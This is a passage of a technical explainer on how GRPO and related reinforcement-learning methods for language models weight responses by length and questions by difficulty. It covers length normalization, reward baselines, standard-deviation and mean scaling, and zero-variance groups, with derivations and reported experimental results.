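A common objection to removing the divisor is that a few very long responses can then dominate an update. He et al. express this in terms of variance. If each token's contribution to the gradient has about the same variance $V$ and the contributions are uncorrelated, the gradient from a response of length $L_i$ has variance of about $V L_i$. They checked this approximation on Qwen2.5-7B by sampling 128 responses to one mathematics question. In the attention layers they examined, the squared distance between a response's gradient and the average gradient rose roughly in proportion to length.

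To compare rules that produce updates of different sizes, He and colleagues divide the standard deviation of the update by the magnitude of its mean. This ratio is lowest for GRPO and equally high for DAPO and Dr. GRPO. In the example group, the ratio is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\sum_i 1/L_i}=8$ for GRPO and to $\sqrt{\sum_i L_i}/G=10.5$ for the other two, so removing the length divisor makes the update about 30% noisier relative to its size.

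ΔL normalization chooses the weights that minimize the variance $V\sum_i L_i w_i^2$ while keeping their sum at $1/M$. The solution is to weight each response in inverse proportion to its length. A parameter α between 0 and 1 softens this:

$$w_i=\frac{1}{M}\cdot\frac{L_i^{-\alpha}}{\sum_{j=1}^{G}L_j^{-\alpha}}$$

Setting α to 0 gives Dr. GRPO's constant divisor, and setting it to 1 gives the least variance. Values in between let long responses contribute more than they do at α = 1, but add some variance.

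He et al. call the method unbiased for every α. Their proof treats each response's gradient as an independent measurement of the same true gradient, with longer responses giving noisier measurements. Statisticians combine readings from instruments of different precision this way, but the approach requires the average gradient to be the same at every length. The model's policy determines length as well as content, and long responses differ from short ones in more than noise.

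With α = 1, the weights are GRPO's multiplied by a single number for the group, so the preference for long wrong answers over short ones is unchanged. The normalization does stop updates from shrinking as responses get longer during training, as they do under GRPO. Many training runs already offset part of that shrinkage by using optimizers that adjust each step for the recent size of the gradient.

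He et al. nonetheless report that their rule was more stable and ended with higher accuracy in every setting they tested. They trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B on the Countdown puzzle and on mathematics, with length limits of 3,072 and 8,192 tokens. With the 3B model on Countdown, DAPO reached 86.6% accuracy after 1,000 steps. DAPO with ΔL normalization reached the same accuracy after 375 steps and finished 4.6 percentage points higher.

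These gains suggest that noise can matter more than the length bias, at least on that puzzle. But Nohara and colleagues found that GRPO's averaging made Qwen3-1.7B-Base unstable, even though it is the least noisy rule according to the variance argument.

### A length preference adjusted during training

Wang, Zhao and colleagues start from DAPO's equal token weights and add a preference for long or short responses. They standardize each length within its group and raise the result to a power λ. A softmax function, which turns any set of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1, then produces the weights:

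$$h_i=1+\frac{1}{9}\cdot\frac{L_i-\operatorname{mean}(L)}{\operatorname{std}(L)},\qquad w_i=\frac{G}{N}\cdot\frac{e^{h_i^{\lambda}}}{\sum_j e^{h_j^{\lambda}}}$$

With λ = 0, every response has the same weight per token, as in DAPO. A positive λ favors long responses and a negative one favors short responses. Training starts at λ = 0 and updates λ by gradient descent on the same loss as the model's parameters.

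Adjusting λ changes the token weights gradually. In the example group, λ = −1 gives a token in a 1,600-token wrong answer 80% of the weight of a token in a 400-token one. Matching GRPO's ratio of 25% would take a λ of about −6.3.

The loss is less clearly a good guide for setting λ. It falls whenever the rule shifts weight from responses with negative advantages to responses with positive ones. In the example group, lowering λ does this because the wrong responses are longer. The loss then falls even though the model answers no question better, and the penalty on long wrong answers becomes lighter again. If wrong answers are usually longer than correct ones, setting λ this way tends to restore part of the incentive that equal token weights removed.

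The experiments used 8,523 of the harder MATH problems and eight mathematics benchmarks. λ-GRPO reached average scores of 37.8, 43.8 and 53.5 on Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. It beat GRPO by between 1 and 2 points at each size, and it beat equal token weights by 1.3, 1.0 and 1.6 points. Equal token weights beat GRPO by less than a point at every size.

### A limit on what length weights can do

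A theorem from July 2026 may explain why none of these rules meets every demand. In *On the Impossibility of Unbiased and Length-Invariant Policy Optimization with Outcome Rewards*, Fei Ding and five coauthors prove that no weighting based on length can be both unbiased and length-neutral when the reward is a single score for the whole response. According to Schwab, the paper examines whether the two properties are compatible across whole classes of policies, under explicit assumptions about which policies the model can represent (realizability).

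The earlier example of wrong answers with 400 and 1,600 tokens shows one form of the conflict. An unbiased update requires their contributions to cancel, which happens only if both lengths have the same weight. The same holds for any other pair of lengths, so an unbiased update needs a constant weight. But with a constant weight, a longer response contributes more terms to the update and, by He and colleagues' approximation, more variance. Giving every response equal influence requires a weight that falls with length, and then the contributions of the two wrong answers no longer cancel.

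The theorem leaves several options open. A training method can use more information than length, as balanced aggregation does when it separates correct from wrong responses. It can score intermediate steps instead of only the outcome. It can also make the responses it compares the same length. Ding, Zhang and colleagues had proposed this last option earlier in 2026, in *Rethinking the Comparison Unit in Sequence-Level Reinforcement Learning*. They argue that responses of different lengths are not properly comparable, and they train on equal-length pairs.

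A developer can also accept some bias. A biased update may still raise the success rate, only less directly than the true gradient would.

### An update that lowers the success rate

Schwab works out when a length-normalized update stops raising the success rate. The question arose because some agents cannot repeat a task under the same conditions, for example after a web page has changed or a payment has gone through. Some training methods for these agents sample one response per task, subtract the batch's average reward, and divide by the response's length, measured in steps.

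Without the length divisor, the baseline drops out of the average update. With it, the baseline's contribution becomes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{b}{L}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\Big]=b\,\nabla\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{L}\Big],$$

which is zero only if a small change to the policy leaves the average of $1/L$ unchanged. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, uses the same identity to analyze errors in the baseline. The choice of baseline therefore affects which direction the average update takes, as well as how noisy it is.

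Schwab's example has a single task with three possible outcomes and a success rate of 0.9. The policy has three adjustable numbers, called logits, which a softmax converts into the outcome probabilities. The last two columns show the average update to each logit and the resulting change in probability, both to first order for a step of size 1.

| Outcome | Probability | Length | Reward | (Reward − 0.9) ÷ length | Change in logit | Change in probability |
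|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 0.1 | 100 | 0 | −0.009 | −0.0019 | +0.0003 |
| Short success | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | +0.100 | +0.0090 | +0.0014 |
| Long success | 0.8 | 100 | 1 | +0.001 | −0.0071 | −0.0017 |

The short success has such a large weighted advantage that it raises the average over all three outcomes to 0.0099. The long success has a weighted advantage of only 0.001, which is below this average, so its logit goes down even though it is a correct answer. Its logit falls by more than the failure's because the long success has most of the probability. The long success loses 0.0017 in probability, of which 0.0014 goes to the short success and 0.0003 to the failure.

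The example has only one task, so a group of responses to the same question would give the same average update direction. Sampling more responses would not help, because the average update itself points the wrong way.

For these probabilities, the update lowers success when the long outcomes are more than about 32.7 times as long as the short one. Schwab gives the exact threshold for any three probabilities $x$, $y$ and $z$ of failure, short success and long success:

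$$1+\frac{(1-x)^2+y^2+z^2}{-y\,Q},\qquad Q=y+x(1-x)-y^2-z^2$$

If $Q$ is zero or positive, no length ratio makes the update harmful. Here $Q=-0.46$, and the threshold ratio is $1+1.46/0.046\approx32.7$. Schwab also checked 1,176 combinations of probabilities on a grid. The update lowered success in none of them at length ratios up to 10, in 3 at a ratio of 20, 156 at 100 and 197 at 250. These counts are weak evidence of how often real tasks would produce a reversal.

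As explained earlier, the update is certain to help if all correct responses have one length and all wrong responses have another. It can hurt only if lengths vary with scores among the correct responses or among the wrong ones. Even then, it helps as long as this effect is small compared with the true gradient.

Natural policy gradient also avoids the reversal in this example. It raises success whenever the policy can set the probability of every outcome independently and each outcome always succeeds or always fails. Language models can't set these probabilities independently, because changing a parameter affects many responses. Schwab shows that natural policy gradient can also lower success when the same three outcomes depend on a single parameter.

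Detecting a reversal from samples is hard. Schwab built an unbiased estimate of whether an update will raise or lower the expected reward. In the three-outcome example, it had the correct sign 75% of the time with 32 responses and 95% with 512. The average value of a simpler estimate, which reuses the same responses in every factor, has the wrong sign for any batch of 2 to 49 responses.

A simulation shows that an early loss can be temporary. At the start of each task, a policy could finish directly, revise or use a tool. Finishing directly took one step and always earned a reward of 1. Revising or using a tool took 50, 100 or 150 steps, depending on the task, and earned varying rewards. The policy initially finished directly 10% of the time and used the tool 80% of the time, for an expected reward of 0.855. Schwab ran each method 32 times with different random seeds.

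After 512 attempts in batches of 32, expected reward had risen by 0.021 without the length divisor and fallen by 0.004 with it. After 8,192 attempts, the policy trained with the divisor was ahead, at 0.971 compared with 0.955. Using each task's exact expected reward as the baseline changed almost nothing, so a more accurate baseline would not have prevented the early drop.

Schwab does not explain the recovery, but it may occur because the simulation's shortest route is also perfect, so a preference for short successes eventually leads to the best policy. If the short route worked only sometimes, there would be less reason to expect the run with the divisor to catch up. Step size also affects the results. Doubling it without the divisor raised the final result to 0.972, about the same as the original run with the divisor. With the step size doubled, the run with the divisor still scored higher,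 at 0.982.

### Baselines that take length into account

The divisor can also stay in place if the baseline changes to match it. Schwab shows that when training divides by length, the baseline

$$b=\frac{\mathbb{E}[R/L]}{\mathbb{E}[1/L]}$$

turns the average update into a true gradient, although of a different objective. This baseline is an average reward in which short responses count for more, and the update raises that same average. In the three-outcome example it is 0.991 instead of 0.9, and the update then raises the success rate. But a policy could also improve this objective at the expense of plain success, since a one-step response counts a hundred times as much as a 100-step one.

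With a constant divisor, there is a case for the opposite weighting. The baseline with the least variance, in Han and Hu's formula, gives more weight to rewards of responses whose scores have a large squared size. If that size grows in proportion to length, as in the approximation by He and colleagues, the formula becomes

$$b=\frac{\sum_j L_jR_j}{\sum_j L_j},$$

an average in which long responses count for more. In the group of eight, correct responses hold 1,000 of the 7,000 tokens, so the baseline is 0.143 instead of 0.25. Before any scaling, a correct response then has an advantage of 0.857 and a wrong one −0.143. Multiplied by their token counts, the two sides are equal at 857.

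A length-weighted baseline thus removes the sign-length coupling that Huang and colleagues identified, without reducing the penalty for longer wrong answers. The update remains unbiased if each response's baseline comes only from the other responses. In this group, the approximation implies a modest reduction in variance of about 9%, and very long responses still contribute the most noise.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has used a length-weighted reward baseline of this general kind since its SWE-1.6 model. It reports in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) that the baseline "significantly stabilizes training". The company trained SWE-2 from Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model, and raised its score on the programming benchmark FrontierCode 1.1 Main from 44.2% to 50.0%. The training also included a penalty on cost and three times as many environments as before, so the gain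 does not measure what the baseline contributed.

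## Dividing by the standard deviation and the weight of each question

Besides dividing by length, which changes how much each response counts, GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This second division changes how much each question counts, which Liu and colleagues called a difficulty bias. When rewards are 0 or 1, a short calculation gives the division's exact effect on the objective.

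### Advantages for k correct responses out of G

If $k$ of the $G$ responses in a group are correct, the mean reward is $k/G$ and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Subtracting the first and dividing by the second gives

$$A_{\text{correct}}=\sqrt{\frac{G-k}{k}},\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=-\sqrt{\frac{k}{G-k}}.$$

When two of eight responses are correct, each correct response has an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one has −0.58. A single correct response among 16 has an advantage of 3.87, while each correct response in an evenly split group has an advantage of 1. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) uses these last two cases to show how strongly scaling can amplify one response over another that earned the same reward. Clipping does not prevent this, because it limits changes in token probabilities and does not change the advantage.

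Mroueh derived the large-group version in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (March 2025). As the group grows, $k/G$ approaches the success rate $p$, so the advantage of a correct response approaches $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and that of a wrong one approaches $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. On a question that the policy solves 1% of the time, a correct response then has an advantage of about 9.9 and a wrong one about −0.1. On a question that it solves 99% of the time, a correct response has an advantage of about 0.1 and a wrong one about −9.9.

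### The arcsine objective

In a large group, the average update for one question is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta\right]=\frac{\nabla p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}=\nabla\big(2\arcsin\sqrt{p}\,\big).$$

The first equality is the policy-gradient formula, with $p$ as both the expected reward and the baseline. The second follows from the chain rule, since the derivative of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ is $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Without scaling, training does gradient ascent on the average of $p$ over the questions. Scaling changes the objective to the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, which rises from 0 to $\pi$ and is steepest near $p=0$ and $p=1$.

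In *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, Davis and Recht published this derivation in October 2025. Others found the same function. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) write in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* that it was also noted in the work on REINFORCE-Ada, and Bay and Yearick (2026) credit Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*.

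Bay and Yearick added an identity in July 2026 that holds for a group of any size. Let $\bar s_+$ be the average score (the gradient of the log-probability) of the correct responses and $\bar s_-$ that of the wrong ones. Leaving length normalization aside, the update from a group that contains both kinds is exactly

$$\sigma\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)\ \text{ with scaling},\qquad \sigma^2\,(\bar s_+-\bar s_-)\ \text{ without},\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}.$$

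This follows from the advantages above. The $k$ correct responses each contribute $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$, for a total of $\sqrt{k(G-k)}$, and the wrong ones total the same amount with the opposite sign. Dividing $\sqrt{k(G-k)}$ by $G$ gives $\sigma$. So after GRPO divides by $\sigma$, the update is still $\sigma$ times the difference between the average scores of the correct and wrong responses.

### Which questions receive the most emphasis

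Researchers have made opposite complaints about dividing by the standard deviation. Liu and colleagues object that it gives too much weight to very easy and very hard questions, and *CurveRL* (2026) describes it the same way. *Harder Is Better* (2026) objects that hard questions have too little influence, because the total update is largest at $p=0.5$ and shrinks as $p$ approaches 0 or 1. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026) calculates that the absolute advantages in a group add up to $2G\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is also largest at $p=0.5$.

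Both calculations are right, but they measure different things. The weight in the table below is the factor that multiplies $\nabla p$, so it measures how heavily training weights a small improvement in a question's success rate. The update size is this weight times $\nabla p$, and in the earlier one-parameter example $\nabla p$ equals $p(1-p)$.

| Success rate | Weight with scaling | Weight without | Update size with scaling | Update size without |
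|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |

A success rate near 0 barely responds to a change in the parameter, so without scaling, the question at 0.5 receives an update 25 times as large as the question at 0.01. Scaling gives the question at 0.01 five times the weight of the question at 0.5, but its update is still only a fifth as large. The same figures hold for easy questions, with 0.9 and 0.99 in place of 0.1 and 0.01. In a real model, the difference between the average scores also varies from question to question, so the update sizes are only a guide.

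The weights in the table also assume large groups. At a success rate of 0.01, 92% of groups of eight contain no correct response and contribute nothing, and when a correct response does appear, its advantage is usually only 2.65. Averaging Bay and Yearick's identity over all groups of eight gives weights of 1.86, 2.33 and 2.61 for the three rows. The hardest question then has 1.4 times the weight of the evenly split one, compared with five times with very large groups. With groups of 64, as in *DeepSeekMath*, the hardest question's weight is 6.7. Implementations often add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, and Davis and Recht show that a larger constant moves the objective back toward plain $p$.

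To see how much scaling matters on real problems, Bay and Yearick used Big-Math, a set of 215,608 mathematics problems with recorded success rates for Llama-3.1-8B, each based on 64 attempts. Under the large-group formulas, questions solved less than 10% or more than 90% of the time account for 13.9% of the total update without scaling and 24.7% with it. In a simulation with groups of eight, a size many developers use, the shares were 14.3% and 17.0%, so scaling changes the emphasis only modestly at that size.

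The simulation ran 150 training steps on 6,000 artificial questions, with starting success rates drawn from Big-Math. The hardest quarter reached an average success rate of 0.99 with scaling and 0.88 without. Each question had its own parameter, so progress on hard questions could not lower success on others. The standard deviation of 0/1 rewards is never above 0.5, so dividing by it at least doubles every update. A higher learning rate in the unscaled run might therefore have closed part of the gap.

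### The case for plain success rate

For a single question, maximizing $p$ and maximizing an increasing function of $p$ are the same goal. Davis and Recht point out that the final optimum is also the same if the model can learn to answer every question correctly. The choice of function matters when questions compete for the model's capacity, and it can affect training speed.

Suppose a change to the model raises one question's success rate from 1% to 2% and lowers another's from 50%. If training maximizes the average of $p$, the change is worthwhile as long as the second question stays above 49%. If it maximizes the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt p$, the change is worthwhile until the second question falls to 45.8%, and a rise from 98% to 99% would justify the same loss. The argument for Dr. GRPO is that a developer who wants the highest average accuracy on the training questions has no reason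 to give up about four points on one question to gain one on another. Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any transformation over $p$ itself, but they don't call GRPO's choice a mistake. They compare the dispute to the one between log loss and hinge loss, two ways of penalizing a classifier's errors that give comparable classifiers with enough data, and think the better choice depends on the task.

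Giving rare successes extra weight also makes sense only if those successes are worth learning from. A verifier that checks only the final answer gives a lucky guess a reward of 1. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* splits the success rate into a part due to reasoning and a part due to guessing. When correct responses are rare, each gets a large advantage, whether it came from reasoning or guessing. If guesses succeed fairly often, they make up a sizable share of the successes that scaling amplifies.

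Scaling can also interfere with other parts of the objective. Developers sometimes penalize drift from a reference model by subtracting a term from the reward. Yao and colleagues show that standardizing afterward rescales this penalty along with the reward, so it can be stronger or weaker than the developer intended, depending on the question. They recommend computing the advantage first and adding the penalty later. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) argues against scaling for a different reason, based on models trained to predict uncertain outcomes.

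### Scaling as an adaptive step size

Ge, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Why GRPO Needs Normalization*, defend dividing by the standard deviation as a way to set the step size for each question. A gradient is reliable only close to the current parameters, so a long step can overshoot where the objective curves sharply. A standard rule therefore sets the step size to $1/L$, where $L$ is an upper bound on the curvature.

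In their model, the curvature of a question's success rate is at most $4X^2p(1-p)$, where $X$ bounds the size of the features that describe each question's possible responses. Success rates near 0 or 1 therefore change almost linearly, so those questions allow longer steps. Because the curvature can rise during a step, the bound over a neighborhood large enough to contain the whole step is $\tfrac52X^2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which matches division by the standard deviation. The first bound alone would suggest dividing by the variance, $p(1-p)$.

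The theory then compares how fast training is guaranteed to approach a point where the gradient is zero. For each question, the smallest squared gradient seen in $T$ steps is at most a constant divided by $T$. Scaling multiplies this bound by

$$C=\tfrac52\times(\text{average standard deviation of the reward during training}).$$

Scaling improves the guarantee if $C$ is below 1, which requires an average standard deviation below 0.4. A question with a fixed success rate would meet this condition if that rate were below 0.2 or above 0.8. Between those values, the guarantee is better without scaling.

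These are upper bounds, and actual training speeds may not follow them. A small gradient is also weak evidence of success, because the gradient of $p$ is nearly zero when the policy almost always fails. The proof assumes that each question has one correct response, that training uses exact gradients, and that response probabilities come from a softmax over linear functions of fixed features. It also assumes that training on one question does not affect any other, which removes the competition between questions that would make the choice of objective matter.

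A second method in the same paper, IS-GRPO, does not need that assumption. It selects questions with probability proportional to their standard deviation and then applies the scaled update. This sampling cancels the division on average, so the expected update points along the gradient of plain average success. Ge and colleagues also prove a convergence guarantee for this method, which is better than the one for unscaled training if the success rates vary enough. A developer could therefore accept their step-size argument and still train for plain success rate by changing how often each question appears.

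Bay and Yearick give a statistical reason for the arcsine. Statisticians have long used it to transform proportions because the noise in a transformed proportion hardly depends on the true value. Okonkwo, Nomand and colleagues (2026), in *Prompts Live on an Arc*, express the same fact geometrically. If progress is measured in $\arcsin\sqrt p$, GRPO gives every question the same weight, except when $p$ is near 0 or 1, where finite groups rarely contain both correct and wrong responses. The arcsine is therefore a convenient scale for measuring progress, but that is no reason to value an improvement from 1% to 2% as much as a four-point improvement elsewhere.

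### Dividing by the group mean

A developer who wants to give hard questions more weight than GRPO does can use MaxRL, the method of *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (Tajwar et al., 2026), which divides each centered reward by the group's mean reward. In the group with two correct responses out of eight, a correct response has an advantage of $0.75/0.25=+3$ and a wrong one has $-1$. In large groups, the average update is $\nabla p/p$, the gradient of $\log p$.

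The name comes from maximum-likelihood training, in which a classifier learns by raising the log-probability of the correct label. Tajwar and colleagues consider $\log p$ the natural objective for any task that is simply right or wrong, and see reinforcement learning on $p$ as an approximation to it. They support this with the series

$$\log p=-\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{(1-p)^k}{k},\qquad \nabla\log p=\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac1k\,\nabla\,\text{pass@}k.$$

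Here $(1-p)^k$ is the probability that $k$ sampled responses all fail, and pass@$k$ is the probability that at least one is correct. Ordinary training maximizes the plain success rate, which is pass@1, so it keeps only the first term. MaxRL with $G$ responses per question keeps the first $G-1$ terms, which makes the weight $\big(1-(1-p)^{G-1}\big)/p$. A larger group therefore brings MaxRL's objective closer to $\log p$, whereas in RLOO a larger group only reduces noise. With groups of eight and a success rate of 0.01, the weight is 6.8 under MaxRL and 2.6 under GRPO.

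The table compares the large-group weights of four divisors. Davis and Recht show that dividing by the variance makes the log-odds the objective. *Harder Is Better* proposes a normalization that keeps the total update constant, which for 0/1 rewards is equivalent to dividing by the variance.

| Divisor | Training climbs | Weight at p = 0.99 | Weight at p = 0.5 | Weight at p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
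| None (Dr. GRPO) | $p$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation (GRPO) | $2\arcsin\sqrt p$ | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| Variance | $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ | 101 | 4 | 101 |
| Mean (MaxRL) | $\log p$ | 1.01 | 2 | 100 |

Of the four, only the mean separates hard questions from easy ones. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) derives that MaxRL's update size is proportional to $1-p$, so the hardest questions receive the largest updates. Under this objective, a rise from 1% to 2% on one question makes up for a fall from 50% to 25% on another. *RL2ML* (2026) develops objectives between $p$ and $\log p$ for developers who want less emphasis on hard questions, and CurveRL fits the weights to the distribution of success rates in the training set.

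Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where they could compare it with ordinary maximum-likelihood training. A ResNet-50 network received a reward of 1 for naming the correct class of an ImageNet picture. Plain policy-gradient training started with a low success rate and made little progress, even with many samples per picture. With enough samples, MaxRL performed nearly as well as maximum-likelihood training.

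They then trained a small network of about 3 million parameters to find paths through a million different mazes, with between 4 and 128 attempts per maze. At every pass@$k$ they measured, RLOO with 128 attempts did worse than MaxRL with 4, and GRPO with 128 did worse than MaxRL with 16. The ranking of the three methods matches how much weight each gives to hard questions.

With limited data, MaxRL was slower at first. The researchers trained SmolLM2-360M-Instruct on GSM8K for up to 50 passes through the data. RLOO and GRPO reached their highest accuracy after about 10 passes, while MaxRL overtook them at around 30 and continued to improve. Pass@$k$ fell far below the starting model's level under RLOO and GRPO, but stayed above it for much of the MaxRL run. Their analysis of training dynamics suggests this was because RLOO and GRPO drove the success rates of individual questions toward 0 or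 1, while MaxRL kept them spread out.

The largest experiments trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base for 1,000 steps on about 50,000 mathematics problems, with 16 responses per problem. MaxRL's accuracy was similar to or higher than GRPO's on AIME 2025, BeyondAIME, MATH-500 and Minerva. Its pass@$k$ was higher than both GRPO's and the starting model's in seven of the eight combinations of model and test. With a perfect verifier to pick out correct answers, MaxRL needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO to reach the same result.

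These results are the best evidence that weighting questions by difficulty can help, particularly when a developer can sample many answers and check them. They don't establish whether the benefit comes from MaxRL giving more weight than GRPO to hard questions or from it giving much less to easy ones. Tajwar and colleagues suspect that GRPO's extra weight on easy questions contributes to its falling pass@$k$. Testing a rule that matched GRPO on hard questions but dropped the extra weight on easy ones would help separate the two effects.

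The likelihood argument is also weaker for language models than for classifiers. Davis and Recht note that $\log p$ is a true maximum-likelihood objective only if a question has a single correct response, but many different texts can reach the right answer. MaxRL also requires 0/1 rewards. *ANCORA* (2026), which trains models on questions they write themselves, adopted division by the mean for its mathematical form. Its early runs, which were not a controlled comparison, showed no large or consistent difference between dividing by the mean and dividing by the standard deviation.

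### GRPO-LEAD's difficulty weights

Zhang and Zuo (2025), in *GRPO-LEAD*, keep the standard deviation and multiply the advantages by a further weight. If $\rho$ is the share of correct responses in the group, the weight function is

$$w(\rho)=0.4+\frac{1.1}{1+e^{10(\rho-0.75)}}.$$

The weight $w(\rho)$ falls from about 1.5 at low values of $\rho$ to about 0.5 near $\rho = 1$, most steeply at $\rho = 0.75$. The method multiplies positive advantages by $w(\rho)$ and negative ones by $w(1-\rho)$, so correct responses count for more and wrong ones for less on a hard question, and the reverse on an easy one. Zhang and Zuo intended this to direct learning toward difficult problems.

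With 0/1 rewards, the average update does not have that effect. By the formula given earlier for separate weights on correct and wrong responses, the two combine in large groups into a single factor for the question,

$$(1-p)\,w(p)+p\,w(1-p).$$

Replacing $p$ with $1-p$ leaves this unchanged, so a question solved 10% of the time receives the same factor as one solved 90% of the time. The factor also stays between 1.36 and 1.50 at every success rate, so the average update is nearly a constant multiple of GRPO's. In individual groups, the weights still add a push toward whatever responses the policy sampled on hard questions and away from those it sampled on easy ones, but these pushes cancel on average. GRPO-LEAD's rewards also vary with the length of correct responses, so the symmetry is not exact in its experiments.

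Those experiments started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and used about 9,000 mathematics problems with eight responses each. Zhang and Zuo first added a reward for short correct answers to GRPO, then added the difficulty weights. The weights raised average accuracy from 43.8% to 45.8% on AIME 2024 and from 30.8% to 32.5% on AIME 2025. Each test has 30 problems, so each gain is about half a problem. Accuracy rose further, to 47.0% and 34.5%, when they also gave wrong answers a reward of −1. A 14-billion-parameter model reached 65.0% and 53.9%, but its training combined all three changes with extra worked solutions and a harder second set of problems. Zhang and Zuo lacked the compute to search for good values of the constants in the weight function, so the small gains may be weak evidence about difficulty weighting in general.

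## The group mean as a baseline for hard and easy questions

Dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts. In *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that the earlier step of subtracting the group mean understates advantages on hard questions and overstates them on easy ones, so the policy learns too little from the hard ones. Their theorem is correct, but it covers only groups that contain both correct and wrong responses. Averaged over all groups, the update from each question is the same fraction of the true gradient, whether the question is hard or easy.

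### What happens in mixed groups

For a question with success rate $p$, the probability of a zero-variance group, with all responses correct or all wrong, is

$$p^G+(1-p)^G.$$

With eight responses to a question, the chance that all of them receive the same reward is 0.8% at a success rate of 0.5 and 66% at 0.05 or 0.95. GRPO gets no learning signal from such a group, because every reward equals the group mean. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu, 2026) describes this as a natural curriculum, because GRPO then learns only from questions that the policy sometimes answers correctly and sometimes doesn't.

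Yang and colleagues leave zero-variance groups out of their analysis because these groups do not change the model. Excluding them shifts the baseline. A mixed group of eight has at least one correct response, so its mean is at least 0.125. On a question with a success rate of 0.05, every mixed group's mean is therefore too high, averaging 0.149. When the success rate is 0.95, the mean is too low by the same amount on average.

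The average advantages in mixed groups, before any standard-deviation scaling, are

$$\text{correct: }\ \frac{G-1}{G}\cdot\frac{1-p}{1-p^{G-1}},\qquad \text{wrong: }\ -\frac{G-1}{G}\cdot\frac{p}{1-(1-p)^{G-1}}.$$

The denominators $1-p^{G-1}$ and $1-(1-p)^{G-1}$ are the probabilities that at least one of the other responses gets a different reward. The table gives the values for groups of eight. The true advantage is the reward minus $p$.

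| Success rate | Response | True advantage | Average in mixed groups | Average in all groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Correct | +0.95 | +0.831 | +0.831 |
| 0.05 | Wrong | −0.05 | −0.145 | −0.044 |
| 0.95 | Correct | +0.05 | +0.145 | +0.044 |
| 0.95 | Wrong | −0.95 | −0.831 | −0.831 |

Averaged over all groups, the advantage is exactly 7/8 of the true one in every row. This factor applies equally to easy and hard questions, and it accounts for almost all of the understatement for correct responses to the hard question, 0.831 instead of 0.95. The overstatement on the easy question comes from leaving out groups in which all eight responses are correct. When a response to that question is correct, the other seven are also correct 70% of the time, which makes its advantage zero. In the remaining 30% of cases its advantage averages 0.145, so the average over all groups is 30% of that, or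 0.044.

### Why the average update is still right

A general formula by Davis and Recht shows why the factor is the same for every question. Suppose $s$ of the other seven responses are correct. The eighth response has an advantage of $1-(s+1)/8$ if it is correct and $-s/8$ if it is wrong. The gap between the two is

$$\Big(1-\frac{s+1}{8}\Big)-\Big(-\frac{s}{8}\Big)=\frac78.$$

Only this gap affects the average update, because adding the same number to both advantages only changes the baseline. Davis and Recht prove that the average update is $\nabla p$ multiplied by the average gap. The gap is 7/8 for every $s$, so the average update is $\tfrac78\nabla p$ whatever the success rate. This is the same factor that separates the group mean from RLOO.

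This calculation must include the zero-variance groups. If the other seven responses are all correct, a correct eighth response has an advantage of 0 and a wrong one has −7/8. Excluding zero-variance groups would leave only the −7/8 case. Yang and colleagues state explicitly in the revised version of their paper that the group mean is unbiased without the restriction to mixed groups.

An understated advantage in mixed groups does not make the policy learn too little from a hard question, because correct responses are overrepresented in those groups. At a success rate of 0.05, they make up 14.9% of the responses in mixed groups, almost three times their usual share. The average update from a mixed group is therefore $2.60\,\nabla p$, compared with $0.88\,\nabla p$ at a success rate of 0.5. Mixed groups are rarer for the hard question, so the average update over all groups is exactly the same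 multiple of $\nabla p$ at both success rates.

The result does not carry over unchanged to GRPO with standard-deviation scaling, where Yang and colleagues show that an error remains. At a success rate of 0.05, a correct response in a mixed group of eight has an average advantage of 2.35, whereas the large-group formula gives 4.36. This is a shortfall relative to the arcsine objective, but GRPO still gives hard questions more weight than medium ones, as the earlier weights for groups of eight show.

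The mismatch between training and sampling software described earlier can also invalidate the result. Han and Hu show that the group mean can bias the average update when the code clips a separate probability ratio for each token. Subtracting the average weighted score at each position in the text removes this bias.

### Discarding groups and drawing new ones

Many training systems discard zero-variance groups. Whether this changes the weight of hard questions depends on what replaces them.

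*DAPO* (2025) introduced dynamic sampling, which samples more questions than it needs, drops those whose responses are all correct or all wrong, and continues with new questions until the batch is full. Yu and colleagues were concerned that as the policy improves, more groups become entirely correct, leaving fewer useful questions in each batch and making the update smaller and noisier.

Replacing a dropped question with a new one leaves the relative weights of questions unchanged. For groups of eight, the calculation is as follows.

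| Success rate | Share of groups that are mixed | Average update from a mixed group | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | $0.88\,\nabla p$ | $0.875\,\nabla p$ |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 33.7% | $2.60\,\nabla p$ | $0.875\,\nabla p$ |
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 7.7% | $11.3\,\nabla p$ | $0.875\,\nabla p$ |

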